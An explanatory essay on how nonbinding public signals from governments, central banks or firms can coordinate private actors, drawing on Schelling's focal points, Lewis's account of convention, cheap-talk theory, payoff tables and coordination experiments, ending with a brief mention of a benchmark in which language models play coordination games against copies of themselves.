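# Whether public signals from authorities or firms can coordinate private actors without formal rules

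## How a statement that binds nobody can change what people do

Governments, central banks and large firms often make public statements that nobody has to act on. A minister might ask households to save water, a central bank might name the inflation rate it would like to see, or the biggest firm in a trade might remark that prices look low. Sometimes the people who hear such a statement change what they do in a coordinated way, without having agreed to, and sometimes nothing happens. Economists, philosophers and lawyers have tried to explain why the results differ, mostly with game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose). Much of their work goes back to a puzzle that the American economist Thomas Schelling set in the 1950s.

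Two people must meet in New York City on a given day. Neither has been told where or when, they cannot communicate, and each knows that the other has the same instructions. Schelling (1980) reported in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that an absolute majority of the people he asked chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. His sample was small and, by his own account, unscientific; most of the companion puzzles drew about forty answers. Many of the respondents were students at Yale, in New Haven. Schelling later explained to Steelman (2005), in the interview *Thomas Schelling*, that students at New England's single-sex colleges used to meet their dates in New York, where all their trains came in at Grand Central. By 2005 his students almost never gave that answer. The station worked for people who shared a certain experience and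 could count on each other to share it.

The New York pair received no message, but Schelling also imagined a couple who lose each other in a department store and then see a notice from the management. It suggests that people who become separated meet at the information booth on the ground floor. The notice solves the couple's problem without obliging them to do anything.

### The vocabulary

The store's notice is a *public signal*, which is a statement, number or visible act that all the actors can observe and that places no legal duty on them. A *formal rule* is a requirement backed by a legal or contractual penalty, such as a parking limit with a fine. *Tacit coordination* means that actors fit their choices to one another without an explicit agreement, as when two people meet in a narrow corridor and each steps to the right.

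A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, because a driver who switched to the left alone would crash. Everyone driving on the left is also an equilibrium. When a situation has several equilibria, a signal can help actors settle on one. A *focal point* is an option that actors choose because each expects the others to notice and choose it. For example, friends who lose each other at a fairground head for the big wheel.

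*Cheap talk* is a message that costs nothing to send and commits the sender to nothing, like telling a friend that you will probably be in the café around six. Many public signals are cheap talk, but some cost money, as when a firm announces the end of a product and dismantles the factory in front of reporters.

A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else does, until one of them says so aloud. The students learn nothing new about the instructor, only about what their classmates know, but that can be enough to change what people do. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, two people at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can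 see the other's face but not their own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and that he will ring a bell repeatedly until the messy ones have wiped their faces. At the first ring neither moves, since each thinks the cook may mean the other. But if one of them had been clean, the other would have seen no messy face and wiped at once. Each therefore concludes that they must be messy too, and both wipe at the second ring. Both already knew that somebody was messy, but they could not have reasoned this way without the announcement.

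Real people do not reason through endless layers of this kind. The legal scholar Richard McAdams thinks they need only an expectation about what others will do and some reason to believe that the further layers are in place. That is plausible for a store notice, although in some situations a small gap in common knowledge prevents coordination altogether.

### Four channels

In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, McAdams (2000) asked how a law could change behaviour apart from its penalties. He distinguished three things that lawyers tend to conflate: the law's effect on what people expect of each other, the information it gives them about the world, and the sanctions it threatens. The same distinctions are useful for statements that are not law, with one addition from Schelling, that a statement can limit the later choices of the person who makes it.

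A public statement can pick one of several equilibria. McAdams imagines a country with no custom about which side of the road to drive on. The state proclaims "Drive on the right" but attaches no penalty. If the proclamation leads each driver to expect the others to drive on the right, each will want to do the same.

A public statement can change what people do, even when they prefer different outcomes, by changing what they expect each other to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes a standard game in which two people want to dine together but prefer different restaurants. The first gets 2 if they meet at Luigi's, 1 if they meet at Fabio's and nothing if they miss each other; the second has the reverse preference. If the first person believes the second will go to Fabio's with probability *q*, then going to Fabio's is worth *q* to her and going to Luigi's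 is worth 2(1 − *q*), so Fabio's is the better choice once *q* exceeds two-thirds. Any remark that both of them hear, and that raises *q* from a half to three-quarters, will therefore send her to Fabio's without changing her preferences or what she gets from eating there.

Schelling gave his respondents a hypothetical case in which one person has lost $16 and another has found it. The two quarrel over the reward, and the house orders each to write down a claim. They forfeit the money if their claims total more than $16. A respected mediator then separately suggests to each that the owner take $11 and the finder $5, tells each that the other is hearing the same suggestion, and leaves. All fifteen people who answered, eight as owners and seven as finders, claimed the amount the mediator had suggested.

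A public statement can coordinate people who don't trust its source. McAdams points out that a front-page story about one of three possible meeting places could bring two lost people together there even if neither trusts the newspaper. But the message has to stand out alone. Schelling's couple cannot meet at the "lost and found" if the store has several, and when he added extra figures to one of his puzzles, the obvious answer no longer stood out. The actors also have to want to match. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, analysed firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one, and found that cheap talk among them brings partial coordination but never complete coordination if their interests conflict even slightly. The mediator's perfect score seems hard to reconcile with this result. One reason may be that Farrell's firms talk to each other and each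 has a stake, while the mediator is a single outside voice. Another is surely that an experiment with fifteen people playing for imaginary money is a weak test.

A statement can change what people do by informing them about the world. The listener acts on its content, so it matters a great deal whether the speaker would lie. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a company with a demanding job and an undemanding one. An applicant, Sally, knows her own ability, but the company does not. If she would be bored in the easy job when able and miserable in the hard one when less able, she has no reason to lie, so she says which she is and the company believes her. But if the hard job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able either way, and the company learns nothing from her claim.

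The intermediate case matters more in practice. Sally would like to seem somewhat better than she is, but not so much better that she lands in a job she cannot do. Precise claims are then worthless, because she would always exaggerate them a little. Vague claims can still be honest, because moving up to the next category may exaggerate her ability more than she wants. The wider the gap between the speaker's interests and the listener's, the vaguer credible talk has to become. Farrell and Rabin note that even where interests agree, a rational listener could always ignore talk, though they find it absurd to suppose that people with a common language would do so in Sally's first case. They recommend that any listener ask why the speaker would want them to think something, and members of a large audience can ask this as well as a single company can.

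A nonbinding statement can change what people do by hinting at a later penalty or reward. Suppose a bank supervisor remarks in a speech that dividends look rather high this year. The remark has no legal force, but next spring the same supervisor will rule on several of the banks' merger plans. Schelling worked out the basic logic with two players, North and East, who face each other in two separate games. North lets East know that unless East gives way in one game, North will make a choice that East dislikes in the other. If East believes this, East gives way, and North never has to carry out the threat.

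A hint of this kind fails when the audience doubts that the sender has the power or would use it. It also fails when the two matters are separated, so Schelling advises the threatened side to give each matter to a different agent, whose pay depends only on that matter. This channel is hard to study because a successful threat leaves no penalty to observe. From outside, banks that cut their dividends for fear of the supervisor look the same as banks that found the speech convincing.

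A statement can change what others do by committing the sender. For example, two parachutists land some distance apart, and neither wants to walk. One radios his position and says that his transmitter works but his receiver does not, and that he will stay where he is until the other arrives. The other has to do all the walking, because no counter-offer can get through. The announcement works by removing the sender's freedom to bargain, so it is no longer cheap talk. But it works only if the hearer believes the receiver is broken. A parachutist with a working radio would gain from saying the same thing, so a careful hearer would want some evidence.

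A single statement can work in all four ways at once. Drivers might follow "Drive on the right" because they expect others to, because they suppose the state knows something about the roads, because they fear a fine next year, or because the state has already ordered its own buses to the right and will not reverse the order. Knowing which reason matters helps explain why a signal failed and what might fix it. If people heard two competing suggestions, a more prominent announcement may settle which one to follow, but it won't help if they suspect the speaker of self-interest. If people follow an official's statements only because the official controls licences, they will probably stop when someone else takes over that power.

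### Conventions without an enforcer

A store notice solves one couple's problem on one afternoon. The American philosopher David Lewis used Schelling's games to explain how behaviour can persist for years with nobody policing it. His *Convention* (1969) was a reply to W. V. Quine, who had doubted that language could rest on convention because people could hardly have agreed on the meanings of words before they had any words to agree in. Lewis set out to describe conventions that need no agreement. In one of his cases, a telephone call drops after three minutes and both parties want to go on talking. They will succeed if one rings back while the other waits, but fail if both ring or both wait. Neither cares much which of them calls.

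Suppose that in some town the original caller always rings back. Lewis's full definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, makes this a convention if the following things are true, and are common knowledge, whenever a call drops:

1. Everyone conforms to the regularity.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
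4. Everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do.
5. There is an incompatible alternative (the person who received the call rings back) that everyone would prefer all to follow, provided that at least all but one followed it.

The fifth clause makes the convention arbitrary, since the town could have settled on the other practice. The second and fourth describe what keeps it going. I wait because I expect you to ring, and you ring because you expect me to wait. The call resumes, which gives us both another reason to expect the same next time. Neither of us would do better by acting differently, so the convention needs no enforcer. A public signal may have been necessary to get the town started, or to move it from one practice to the other. Once expectations have settled, people go by what others did last time, even if everyone has forgotten the original announcement.

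Lewis's account is arguably still the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), but nearly every clause has its critics. The objection most relevant to public signals concerns sanctions. People reproach and distrust those who break conventions, so some philosophers think Lewis mistook a practice that depends on enforcement for one that sustains itself. Lewis had already agreed that conventions tend to become norms, and that people will reproach someone who acts against both his own preferences and theirs. But he held that the reproach results from the convention and isn't needed to sustain it. Margaret Gilbert replied that this makes the link between convention and obligation accidental, when in her view it is essential. The dispute matters little to whether a practice can survive without a court or an inspector, since on either view any enforcement comes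 from the participants themselves.

Lewis acknowledged that an equilibrium can leave everyone worse off than some other combination of choices would. His examples also include a few contented firms that each keep their prices in the range they expect of the others. This suits the firms, but the example leaves out their customers.

### What would count as success

A public signal has coordinated people without formal rules if it passes three tests.

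Behaviour must change. Applause, signatures and favourable press coverage do not count unless the actors then do something that they were not doing before.

A signal has coordinated people only if it caused the change in their behavior. If somebody had put up a poster in New Haven in 1955 telling people to meet at Grand Central at noon, most of those trying to meet in New York would have seemed to obey it, because they would have chosen that place and time anyway. Measuring a signal's effect therefore requires knowing what the same people would have done without it, which is usually hard to establish outside a laboratory. McAdams acknowledged that the evidence for his own theory was limited. The experiments he could cite showed that suggestions from third parties help people coordinate, but none of them tested law, and he called their support indirect and speculative.

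The change must also last without any penalty that a court, a contract or the sender could impose. Disapproval among the actors themselves does not rule out success, for the reason Lewis gave. But compliance does not count as success if it would end once the sender lost its *backstop*, the power it holds in reserve in case the audience ignores the signal.

Schelling's favourite real case shows how hard the tests are to apply. He told Steelman that the Eisenhower administration had repeatedly described nuclear weapons as weapons like any other, but that the Kennedy and Johnson administrations treated them as fundamentally different, and their statements helped build a consensus that using them was taboo. He thought this consensus may have dissuaded Nixon from using them in Vietnam, but he made no stronger claim about the cause. The non-use of nuclear weapons is documented and has lasted, but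 so has the fear of retaliation among nuclear-armed states, so nobody has been able to observe the taboo's effect on them without the threat of a penalty.

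## Working out what kind of situation the actors face

Schelling's store notice works because each partner wants to be wherever the other is. Many public signals reach actors whose interests are less aligned. A signal that coordinates one group can have no effect on another, or even discourage people from doing something they would otherwise have done. Someone planning a signal therefore needs to know what each actor gains or loses by each choice, given what the others do.

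Game theorists describe such a situation with a payoff table. The rows are one player's choices and the columns are the other's. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

### Four games

In a *pure coordination* game the players only want to match. Farrell and Rabin imagine two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together and don't mind which of the good restaurants in town they choose. With two restaurants the table looks like this:

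| | Roberto: Eatery 1 | Roberto: Eatery 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Susan: Eatery 1** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Susan: Eatery 2** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." The remark is what Farrell and Rabin call *self-signalling*, because she would want Roberto to believe it only if she were going there. It is also *self-committing*, because if she thinks he believes it, she has good reason to go. Since the remark has both properties, Roberto can safely believe her.

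In an *assurance game*, each player prefers to cooperate if enough others do, and not otherwise. The standard example, which goes back to Rousseau, is a hunt. Artemis and Calliope can catch a stag if both go after it. Either can catch rabbits alone, and catches a few more when the other is chasing the stag.

| | Calliope: stag | Calliope: rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis: stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
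| **Artemis: rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Two hunters are in a Nash equilibrium when both hunt stag, and also when both hunt rabbits. A signal could move them from rabbits to stag by persuading each that the other will hunt stag.

In a game of *chicken* each player wants to press ahead if the other gives way, but both do badly if neither does. Suppose two firms are thinking of expanding in a market that has room for only one expansion:

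| | Firm 2: hold back | Firm 2: expand |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: hold back** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Firm 1: expand** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

If a minister asks both firms to hold back and each expects the other to comply, the request will fail. A firm that expects its rival to hold back gets 4 by expanding and only 3 by holding back too, so both expand and both get 0. Announcing that Firm 1 will expand and Firm 2 will hold back works better. Firm 2 would prefer the reverse, but once it expects Firm 1 to expand, it gets 2 by holding back and 0 by expanding.

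In a game of chicken, a signal has to distinguish between the players. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, makes a similar point about drivers who meet at a crossroads, where one needs to go and the other to stop. If nothing distinguishes the drivers, the population settles at half going and half stopping, so a random pair has one of each only half the time. A traffic light solves the problem by showing them different colours.

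The fourth game is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. In Farrell and Rabin's version, Susan and Roberto are working on a joint project:

| | Roberto: high effort | Roberto: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Susan: high effort** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **Susan: low effort** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Susan may promise high effort, but she would want Roberto to believe her even if the promise were false, and she has no reason to keep it if he does. If they play only once, low effort by both is the only equilibrium, so a signal cannot help them coordinate on a better one. Repeated play can change this, because each can then respond to the other's low effort with low effort in later rounds.

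Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested a dilemma of this kind on students in Barcelona. One player in each pair sent a written message before both chose. Senders promised to cooperate in 79% of rounds, but after such a promise, senders and receivers each cooperated only about one time in ten.

Farrell and Rabin point to other studies, with moderate stakes, in which people behaved as if they wanted to cooperate as long as the other person did too. For those people the game was really an assurance game. A table of profits can therefore mislead if the actors also care about fairness, and an outsider may find it hard to tell whether they do.

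### Ten firms and a test

With more than two actors, a small change in who receives the benefit can reverse the effect of an announcement. Suppose ten firms can each adopt a security test at a cost of 2, and a benefit worth 5 arises if at least eight adopt it.

In Version A only the adopters receive the benefit. Perhaps the test comes with a label that customers start to look for once most of the trade carries it. One firm's payoffs are as follows:

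| | Six or fewer others adopt | Seven or more others adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **Adopt** | −2 | 3 |
| **Stay out** | 0 | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability the firm assigns to at least seven others adopting. Adopting is worth 5*p* − 2 on average and staying out is worth nothing, so the firm adopts if *p* is at least 2/5. This is an assurance game with two equilibria, one in which all ten firms adopt and one in which none does. If a trade association announces that all ten will adopt, and the firms believe it, each expects the other nine to adopt and therefore adopts, which makes the announcement true.

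In Version B all ten firms get the benefit, including those that stay out, perhaps because fraudsters leave the whole trade alone once eight firms run the test.

| | Six or fewer others adopt | Exactly seven others adopt | Eight or nine others adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adopt** | −2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Stay out** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The firm's decision now affects the benefit only if exactly seven others adopt. If fewer do, the firm would spend 2 and get nothing, and if more do, it would get the benefit without adopting. Let *s* be the probability that exactly seven others adopt. Adopting yields 5*s* − 2 more than staying out, so the firm adopts only if *s* is at least 2/5. This is a *free-rider problem*, in which each actor prefers that others pay for a benefit everyone receives.

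In this case, the announcement that all ten firms will adopt is self-defeating. A firm that believes it expects the nine others to adopt, so it would get 5 by staying out and only 3 by adopting. Every firm reasons this way, so none adopts.

More general encouragement won't help either. If a firm thinks that the other nine decide independently and each adopt with the same probability, the chance that exactly seven adopt is at most about 31%, reached when that probability is 7/9. The firm needs 40%.

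The association can do better by naming eight firms. Each named firm then expects exactly seven others to adopt, so it gets 3 if it adopts and nothing if it stays out. Each of the two unnamed firms expects eight others to adopt, so it gets 3 if it adopts and 5 if it stays out. No firm gains by changing its choice alone, so the announcement can be self-fulfilling.

Naming eight firms has two weaknesses. There are 45 ways to choose eight firms from ten, and every firm would rather be one of the two left out, so the association can expect a lot of lobbying over the list. The plan also leaves no room for a named firm to drop out. In Version A, two firms can drop out without harm, and a firm will adopt if it thinks each of the others is, independently, about 68% likely to adopt. In Version B, a named firm needs to think each of the other seven is about 88% likely to adopt, even if it is sure the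 unnamed firms will stay out.

### Aumann's objection

The announcement in Version A worked because the firms believed it. In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), the game theorist Robert Aumann used the payoffs in the hunting table above to question whether players in some assurance games have any reason to believe each other.

Suppose Artemis thinks that Calliope will hunt stag with probability *p*. Hunting stag is then worth 9*p* to Artemis, and hunting rabbits is worth 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or 7 + *p*. She should hunt stag only if *p* is at least 7/8. If *p* is 1/2, for example, hunting stag is worth 4.5 to her and hunting rabbits is worth 7.5.

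In a symmetric two-player game like this one, an equilibrium is *risk-dominant* if its action is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action. Both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium, but the rabbit equilibrium is risk-dominant.

Artemis might promise to hunt stag in order to raise Calliope's confidence to 7/8. Whether Artemis plans to hunt stag or rabbits, she does better if Calliope hunts stag, getting 9 rather than 0 in the first case and 8 rather than 7 in the second. She would therefore make the same promise in both cases, so it is not self-signalling, although it is self-committing because she does best to keep it if Calliope believes it. Aumann concluded, in the passage Charness quotes, that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

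The objection persuaded John Harsanyi. His 1988 theory with Reinhard Selten gave priority to the equilibrium everyone prefers, but by 1995 he wanted to select equilibria by risk dominance alone. Other theorists still expect talk to lead to better outcomes. In *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, Heller and Kuzmics (2020) study "communication-proof" equilibria, in which players who have already talked could not use another chance to talk to move together to an equilibrium that is better for them. Two hunters who settle on rabbits fail this test if they trust each other's promises, but Aumann doubted that they would.

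Joseph Farrell had replied in 1988, when Aumann's argument was already circulating, that it was compelling if Artemis chooses her prey before she speaks, but less clearly so if she speaks first. Once she thinks Calliope has believed her, hunting stag is also best for Artemis, so Calliope has some reason to believe her. Farrell and Rabin later wrote that they saw the force of Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would still help a good deal. Charness observes that both positions are internally consistent and that the choice between them depends on what people believe.

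### What happened when people talked

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested the objection with students in Manchester. They compared two games in which both players earned 1,000 points if they both took a risky option, and a player who took it alone got nothing. In the first game, the safe option earned 800 points whatever the other player did, so a player who intended to play safe had no reason to mislead anyone. In the second, it earned 900 if the other player took the risk and 700 if not, which gave a player who intended to play safe a reason to mislead, as in Aumann's problem. Both players announced their intentions at the same time and then chose.

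Players made similar announcements in the two games but then chose differently. When both players had announced the risky option, both went on to choose it 137 out of 148 times (93%) in the game without Aumann's problem, and 32 out of 130 times (25%) in the game with it. Taking the risk required a little more confidence in the game with Aumann's problem, 7/8 rather than 4/5. But students who could not send messages played the two games almost identically, so this difference in risk probably does not explain the result.

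In Charness's assurance games, only one player in each pair sent a message, and the results were far more favourable to talk. He used three sets of payoffs, which required confidence of 2/3, 5/6 and 7/8, and found no appreciable difference between them. He also tested Farrell's reply by having some senders record their decisions before writing their messages, which the receivers knew.

| Experiment | Both took the risky option, no messages | Both took it, with messages |
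|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, without Aumann's problem | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, with Aumann's problem | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness, message before decision | 16% | 86% |
| Charness, decision before message | 13% | 38% |

The order of events mattered, as Farrell had suggested. The groups behind the 38% average varied widely. Of the six groups in which senders decided first, two cooperated almost throughout, two soon stopped cooperating almost completely, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. With so few groups, Charness's most cautious test could not distinguish these results from those without messages.

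It is less clear why talk helped so much more in Barcelona than in Manchester. Charness ran the Manchester payoffs with his own procedure, and both players took the risk 84% of the time, so the payoffs were not responsible. He also had different students, used handwritten messages instead of computers, and let only one player in each pair speak, but he drew no firm conclusion about the cause. An experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues in 1992 suggests that talk works better when both players speak, at least where Aumann's problem is absent. Both players took the risk 53% of the time when one spoke and 90% when both did.

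Clark and colleagues also tried a game in which players had a positive incentive to tell the truth. Players earned 900 points if both chose the safe option and 1,000 if both chose the risky one. Nearly half the announcements were for the safe option, and play settled on it. The students could probably have trusted each other, but the extra 100 points did not seem worth the risk.

An official who calls for cooperation has a version of Artemis's problem. She would like the firms to cooperate whether or not she expects them to, so they learn little about each other's plans from her appeal. She might do better to report direct evidence of those plans, such as how many firms have already paid for the test.

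### When one laggard is enough

Artemis has to trust only one person. A larger group that needs every member to cooperate has a harder problem, because one doubter can spoil the result and everyone knows it. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) studied this problem in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, using groups of 14 to 16 Texas A&M University students who could not communicate.

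As Crawford describes the design, each student chose an effort level from 1 to 7 in every round, and the experimenters then announced the group's minimum. A student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of that minimum, minus 10 cents for each unit of the student's own effort. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. It was an equilibrium for all students to choose the same effort level, whichever level that was, and every student preferred the equilibrium in which all chose 7.

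Even so, the students' first choices were widely scattered, and within ten rounds 72% of them had reached the lowest effort level. When the experimenters made effort free, 84% immediately chose 7. When they restored the cost, 84% were back at the lowest level within five rounds. The students evidently understood their incentives but lacked confidence in one another.

Some simple arithmetic shows why group size matters. A student choosing between 7 and 1, who expects the others to choose between the same two levels, should pick 7 if the chance that all of them will do so is at least one half. With one partner that means 50% confidence in the partner. With fifteen others who decide independently, it means about 95% confidence in each of them. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collected the fifth-round results of several experiments of this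 type:

| Group size | Number of groups | Everyone chose 7 | At least one person chose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 to 16 | 14 | 0% | 100% |

The pairs did well partly because they stayed together. When Van Huyck and colleagues gave students a new partner in each round, effort varied without a clear trend.

Weber got some large groups to coordinate by starting them small. He began with two players and added others at preannounced times until there were twelve. When the newcomers had seen the group's earlier results, several groups of twelve kept their minimum above the lowest level, and some kept it at 7. When the newcomers had not seen the results, every group ended at the lowest level, as did all five groups that began with twelve. Someone who needs a whole industry to coordinate might therefore start with a few firms and make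 sure that later arrivals can see their results. Weber also notes that large groups find it hard to coordinate even when their members can communicate, so a general appeal on the first day is unlikely to be enough.

Groups do better when they need effort from most members rather than all. In related experiments that Crawford describes, nine students' earnings depended on the group's median effort, so one laggard could do little harm. Nearly all these groups converged on their first-round median. A signal that raises first-round choices could therefore have a lasting effect in such a group, though these experiments did not test one.

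### Identifying the situation in practice

Officials and trade associations rarely have a payoff table, but they can often work out which situation they face from a few facts, such as who receives the benefit. If a firm that stays out gets nothing, as with the label in Version A, a general announcement may work. If the benefit reaches everyone, the sender needs to know whether any single actor could decide the outcome. The minister who asks households to save water has a hard task because no single household decides whether the reservoir lasts until autumn. The appeal depends on households' sense of duty, or on their disapproval of neighbours who keep watering their lawns.

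It also matters whether an actor loses by adopting alone. If it doesn't, it needs no assurance about the others, and the sender may only have to tell it that the option exists. If it does, the sender can estimate how confident the actor must be that enough others will adopt. If the actor loses *L* when too few others adopt and gains *G* when enough do, it must think the chance of enough others adopting is at least *L*/(*L* + *G*). This is 2/(2 + 3), or 40%, for a firm in Version A and 7/(7 + 1), or 87.5%, for Artemis. If an actor would rather stay out even when all the others adopt, *G* is negative and no amount of confidence in the others will persuade it to adopt.

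The number of adopters needed also matters. If eight firms in ten must adopt and only adopters benefit, the effort can succeed without a couple of sceptics. If all ten must adopt, every firm depends on the most nervous one, and the sender may do better to find and reassure that firm than to address the whole trade again. If everyone benefits, whether or not they adopt, the sender needs to know the threshold fairly exactly, because naming one more firm than necessary gives each named firm a reason to drop out.

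A firm's spending on the test so far is better evidence of its intentions than what it says when asked. A firm in Version A will say that it would adopt if the others did, but so will a firm in Version B that hopes to benefit for free, because it also wants the others to adopt.

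## Choosing an option that everyone will pick out

Ten firms may each be willing to adopt a security test if the others do, but still fail to coordinate because five choose one test and five choose another. An authority or firm that wants to help must decide which test to announce. Its announcement will compete with whatever the firms have already noticed, such as last year's practice or the largest firm's preference. A test that already stands out needs less promotion, and even firms that missed the announcement may choose it.

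### What makes an option stand out

An option can stand out by being the only one of its kind. Schelling pointed out that on a map with one house and many crossroads, two people trying to meet will head for the house. If the map has one crossroads and many houses, they will head for the crossroads.

Precedent can make an option stand out even when nothing else favors it, as in Lewis's town, where the original caller always calls back if the call is cut off. A precedent is hard to replace because anyone who departs from it has to trust that the others have heard about the change.

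People tend to settle on round numbers when choosing a quantity. Schelling remarked that a seller who works out his lowest price as $2,507.63 is more or less asking the buyer to take off the $7.63. People also settle on clear boundaries. In Schelling's example of poison gas in the Second World War, both sides could recognise "no gas" as a limit without discussing it, but "some gas" would have left open how much, where and against whom.

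The features that make an option stand out often favour different options. Suppose a minister wants households to use less water during a drought. Last summer's appeal asked for 130 litres a day, 100 is a rounder number, and "no hosepipes" is a clearer boundary than either. Which option stands out also depends on the audience. For a household that thinks in gallons, 100 litres is about 22 gallons, which isn't a round number.

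### What people choose when they want to match

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, compared what people choose for themselves with what they choose in order to match somebody else. One group answered open questions however they liked. The other group answered the same questions, but earned money when their answers matched those of a partner they could not talk to. Some of the most common answers were as follows:

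| Question | Choosing freely | Trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| Any year | 1971 (8%) | 1990 (61%) |
| Any positive number | 7 (11%) | 1 (40%) |
| Any colour | Blue (39%) | Red (59%) |
| Any boy's name | John (9%) | John (50%) |

Students who answered freely mostly gave personal answers. For many, 1971 was probably their birth year, while 1990 was the current year, shared by all of them. People who wanted to match set their own favourites aside, and their answers varied much less.

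Even so, an option has to be very popular before two people can rely on it. The chance that two randomly chosen people both pick an option is the square of the share of people who pick it. With 61% choosing 1990, two people would both write it about 37% of the time. With 40% choosing the number 1, they would both write it 16% of the time.

### Levels and teams

One explanation of these results is that people reason in levels. A level-0 player chooses whatever comes to mind. A level-1 player expects a level-0 partner and chooses what seems most likely to come to that partner's mind. A level-2 player expects a level-1 partner, and so on. Few people seem to go beyond two or three levels.

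This explains the popularity of John quite well. Only 9% wrote it when choosing freely, but that made it the most common name, and anyone who guessed this had a reason to write it. The theory explains the choice of colours less well. If blue comes to mind most often, a level-1 player should choose blue, yet the people who wanted to match mostly chose red. They may have misjudged what others like or reasoned in some other way.

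The main alternative is *team reasoning*. A player asks which rule would be best for both players if both followed it, and then follows that rule instead of predicting what the other will do. "Write the first number" is a better rule than "Write your favourite number" because it leads everybody to 1, whereas favourites differ.

The two theories can recommend different choices. Suppose two friends who cannot communicate have three places to meet: a café and two branches of the same chain, which they cannot tell apart. Each friend gets 10 if they meet at either branch, 9 if they meet at the café, and nothing if they don't meet. A level-1 player who expects her friend to choose at random goes to a branch, because she gets 10/3 on average there and 9/3 at the café. A team reasoner compares what each friend would get if both followed the same rule. If both go to a branch, they meet only half the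 time and each gets 5 on average. If both go to the café, each gets 9, so she goes to the café.

Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, ran experiments with games like this, in which one option differs from two interchangeable ones. Players were more likely to reason as a team when the odd option gave them more equal payoffs than the others did, and less likely when it was worse for both players, as the café is. Many friends would presumably choose different branches and miss each other. Bardsley and Ule (2016) observe in *Focal Points Revisited* that team reasoning might explain much of the data from coordination games, but that a less exotic theory is also available, in which each player responds to what the other is likely to do.

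A sender can often avoid this dispute by naming an option that both theories favour because it comes easily to mind and would also make a good rule for the group. Sometimes the best option to coordinate on is unique but slightly worse for everyone than some alternatives they can't tell apart, as with the café. People may not find that option by themselves, so an announcement could help them a lot.

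### When one side would rather match elsewhere

The people in these experiments mostly didn't care which option they matched on. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested what happens when people do care. They asked people to imagine choosing between two Chicago skyscrapers, the famous Sears Tower and the little-known AT&T Building, with a University of Chicago student as their partner. When both partners would receive $100 for matching on either building, 90% of the 60 respondents chose the Sears Tower, so randomly formed pairs would match 82% of the time.

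They then gave each player a slight preference. One player would receive $101 if both chose one building and $100 if both chose the other, and the partner's payoffs were the reverse. The Sears Tower was as famous as before, but only 60% of 99 respondents chose it. If players in both roles chose it at that rate, random pairs would match 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from tossing coins.

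Those payments were imaginary, but a version with real money and the labels X and Y gave similar results:

| What the two players earned by matching | Expected rate of matching |
|---|---|
| $5 each | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 47% |

The 38% is especially odd because tossing coins would have given 50%. Most players chose the option their partner preferred when ten cents was at stake, but the option they themselves preferred when the stake was a dollar or more. In both cases, partners often ended up choosing different options.

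Reasoning in levels can explain the reversal. Suppose a player thinks her partner will choose the partner's own favourite with probability *p*. Matching there pays her $5, and matching at her own favourite pays her $5.10. She then expects to earn 5*p* dollars by giving way and 5.10(1 − *p*) dollars by insisting, so she does better to give way if *p* exceeds about 0.505. If her own favourite pays $6, *p* has to exceed about 0.545. A player who puts *p* at 0.52 will therefore give way when her own favourite pays only ten cents more, but insist when it pays a dollar more.

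Larger prizes help people match on an obvious label when payoffs are equal, but make little difference when payoffs are unequal.

Later work suggests that some cues remain more effective than others when players' interests conflict. Andrea Isoni and co-authors showed pairs of players a picture of a "bargaining table" with valuable discs lying between them. Each player claimed discs without communicating, and both got nothing if they claimed the same disc. Players tended to claim the discs nearest to them, even when this gave one player more than the other, although the tendency was weaker when their interests conflicted. Nearness may work better than the letter X because it fits everyday ideas about who owns what, so the player who gets less can see some reason for the division. A third party's recommendation may also work better than a bare label in such conflicts, as the unequal split proposed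 by Schelling's mediator did.

Language models show a similar gap between the two situations. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models high-stakes scenarios built on standard games, and had each model play a copy of itself without communicating. The players matched in 80% of cases on average when they only wanted to match, but in 47% when they also preferred different options, like the diners choosing between Luigi's and Fabio's.

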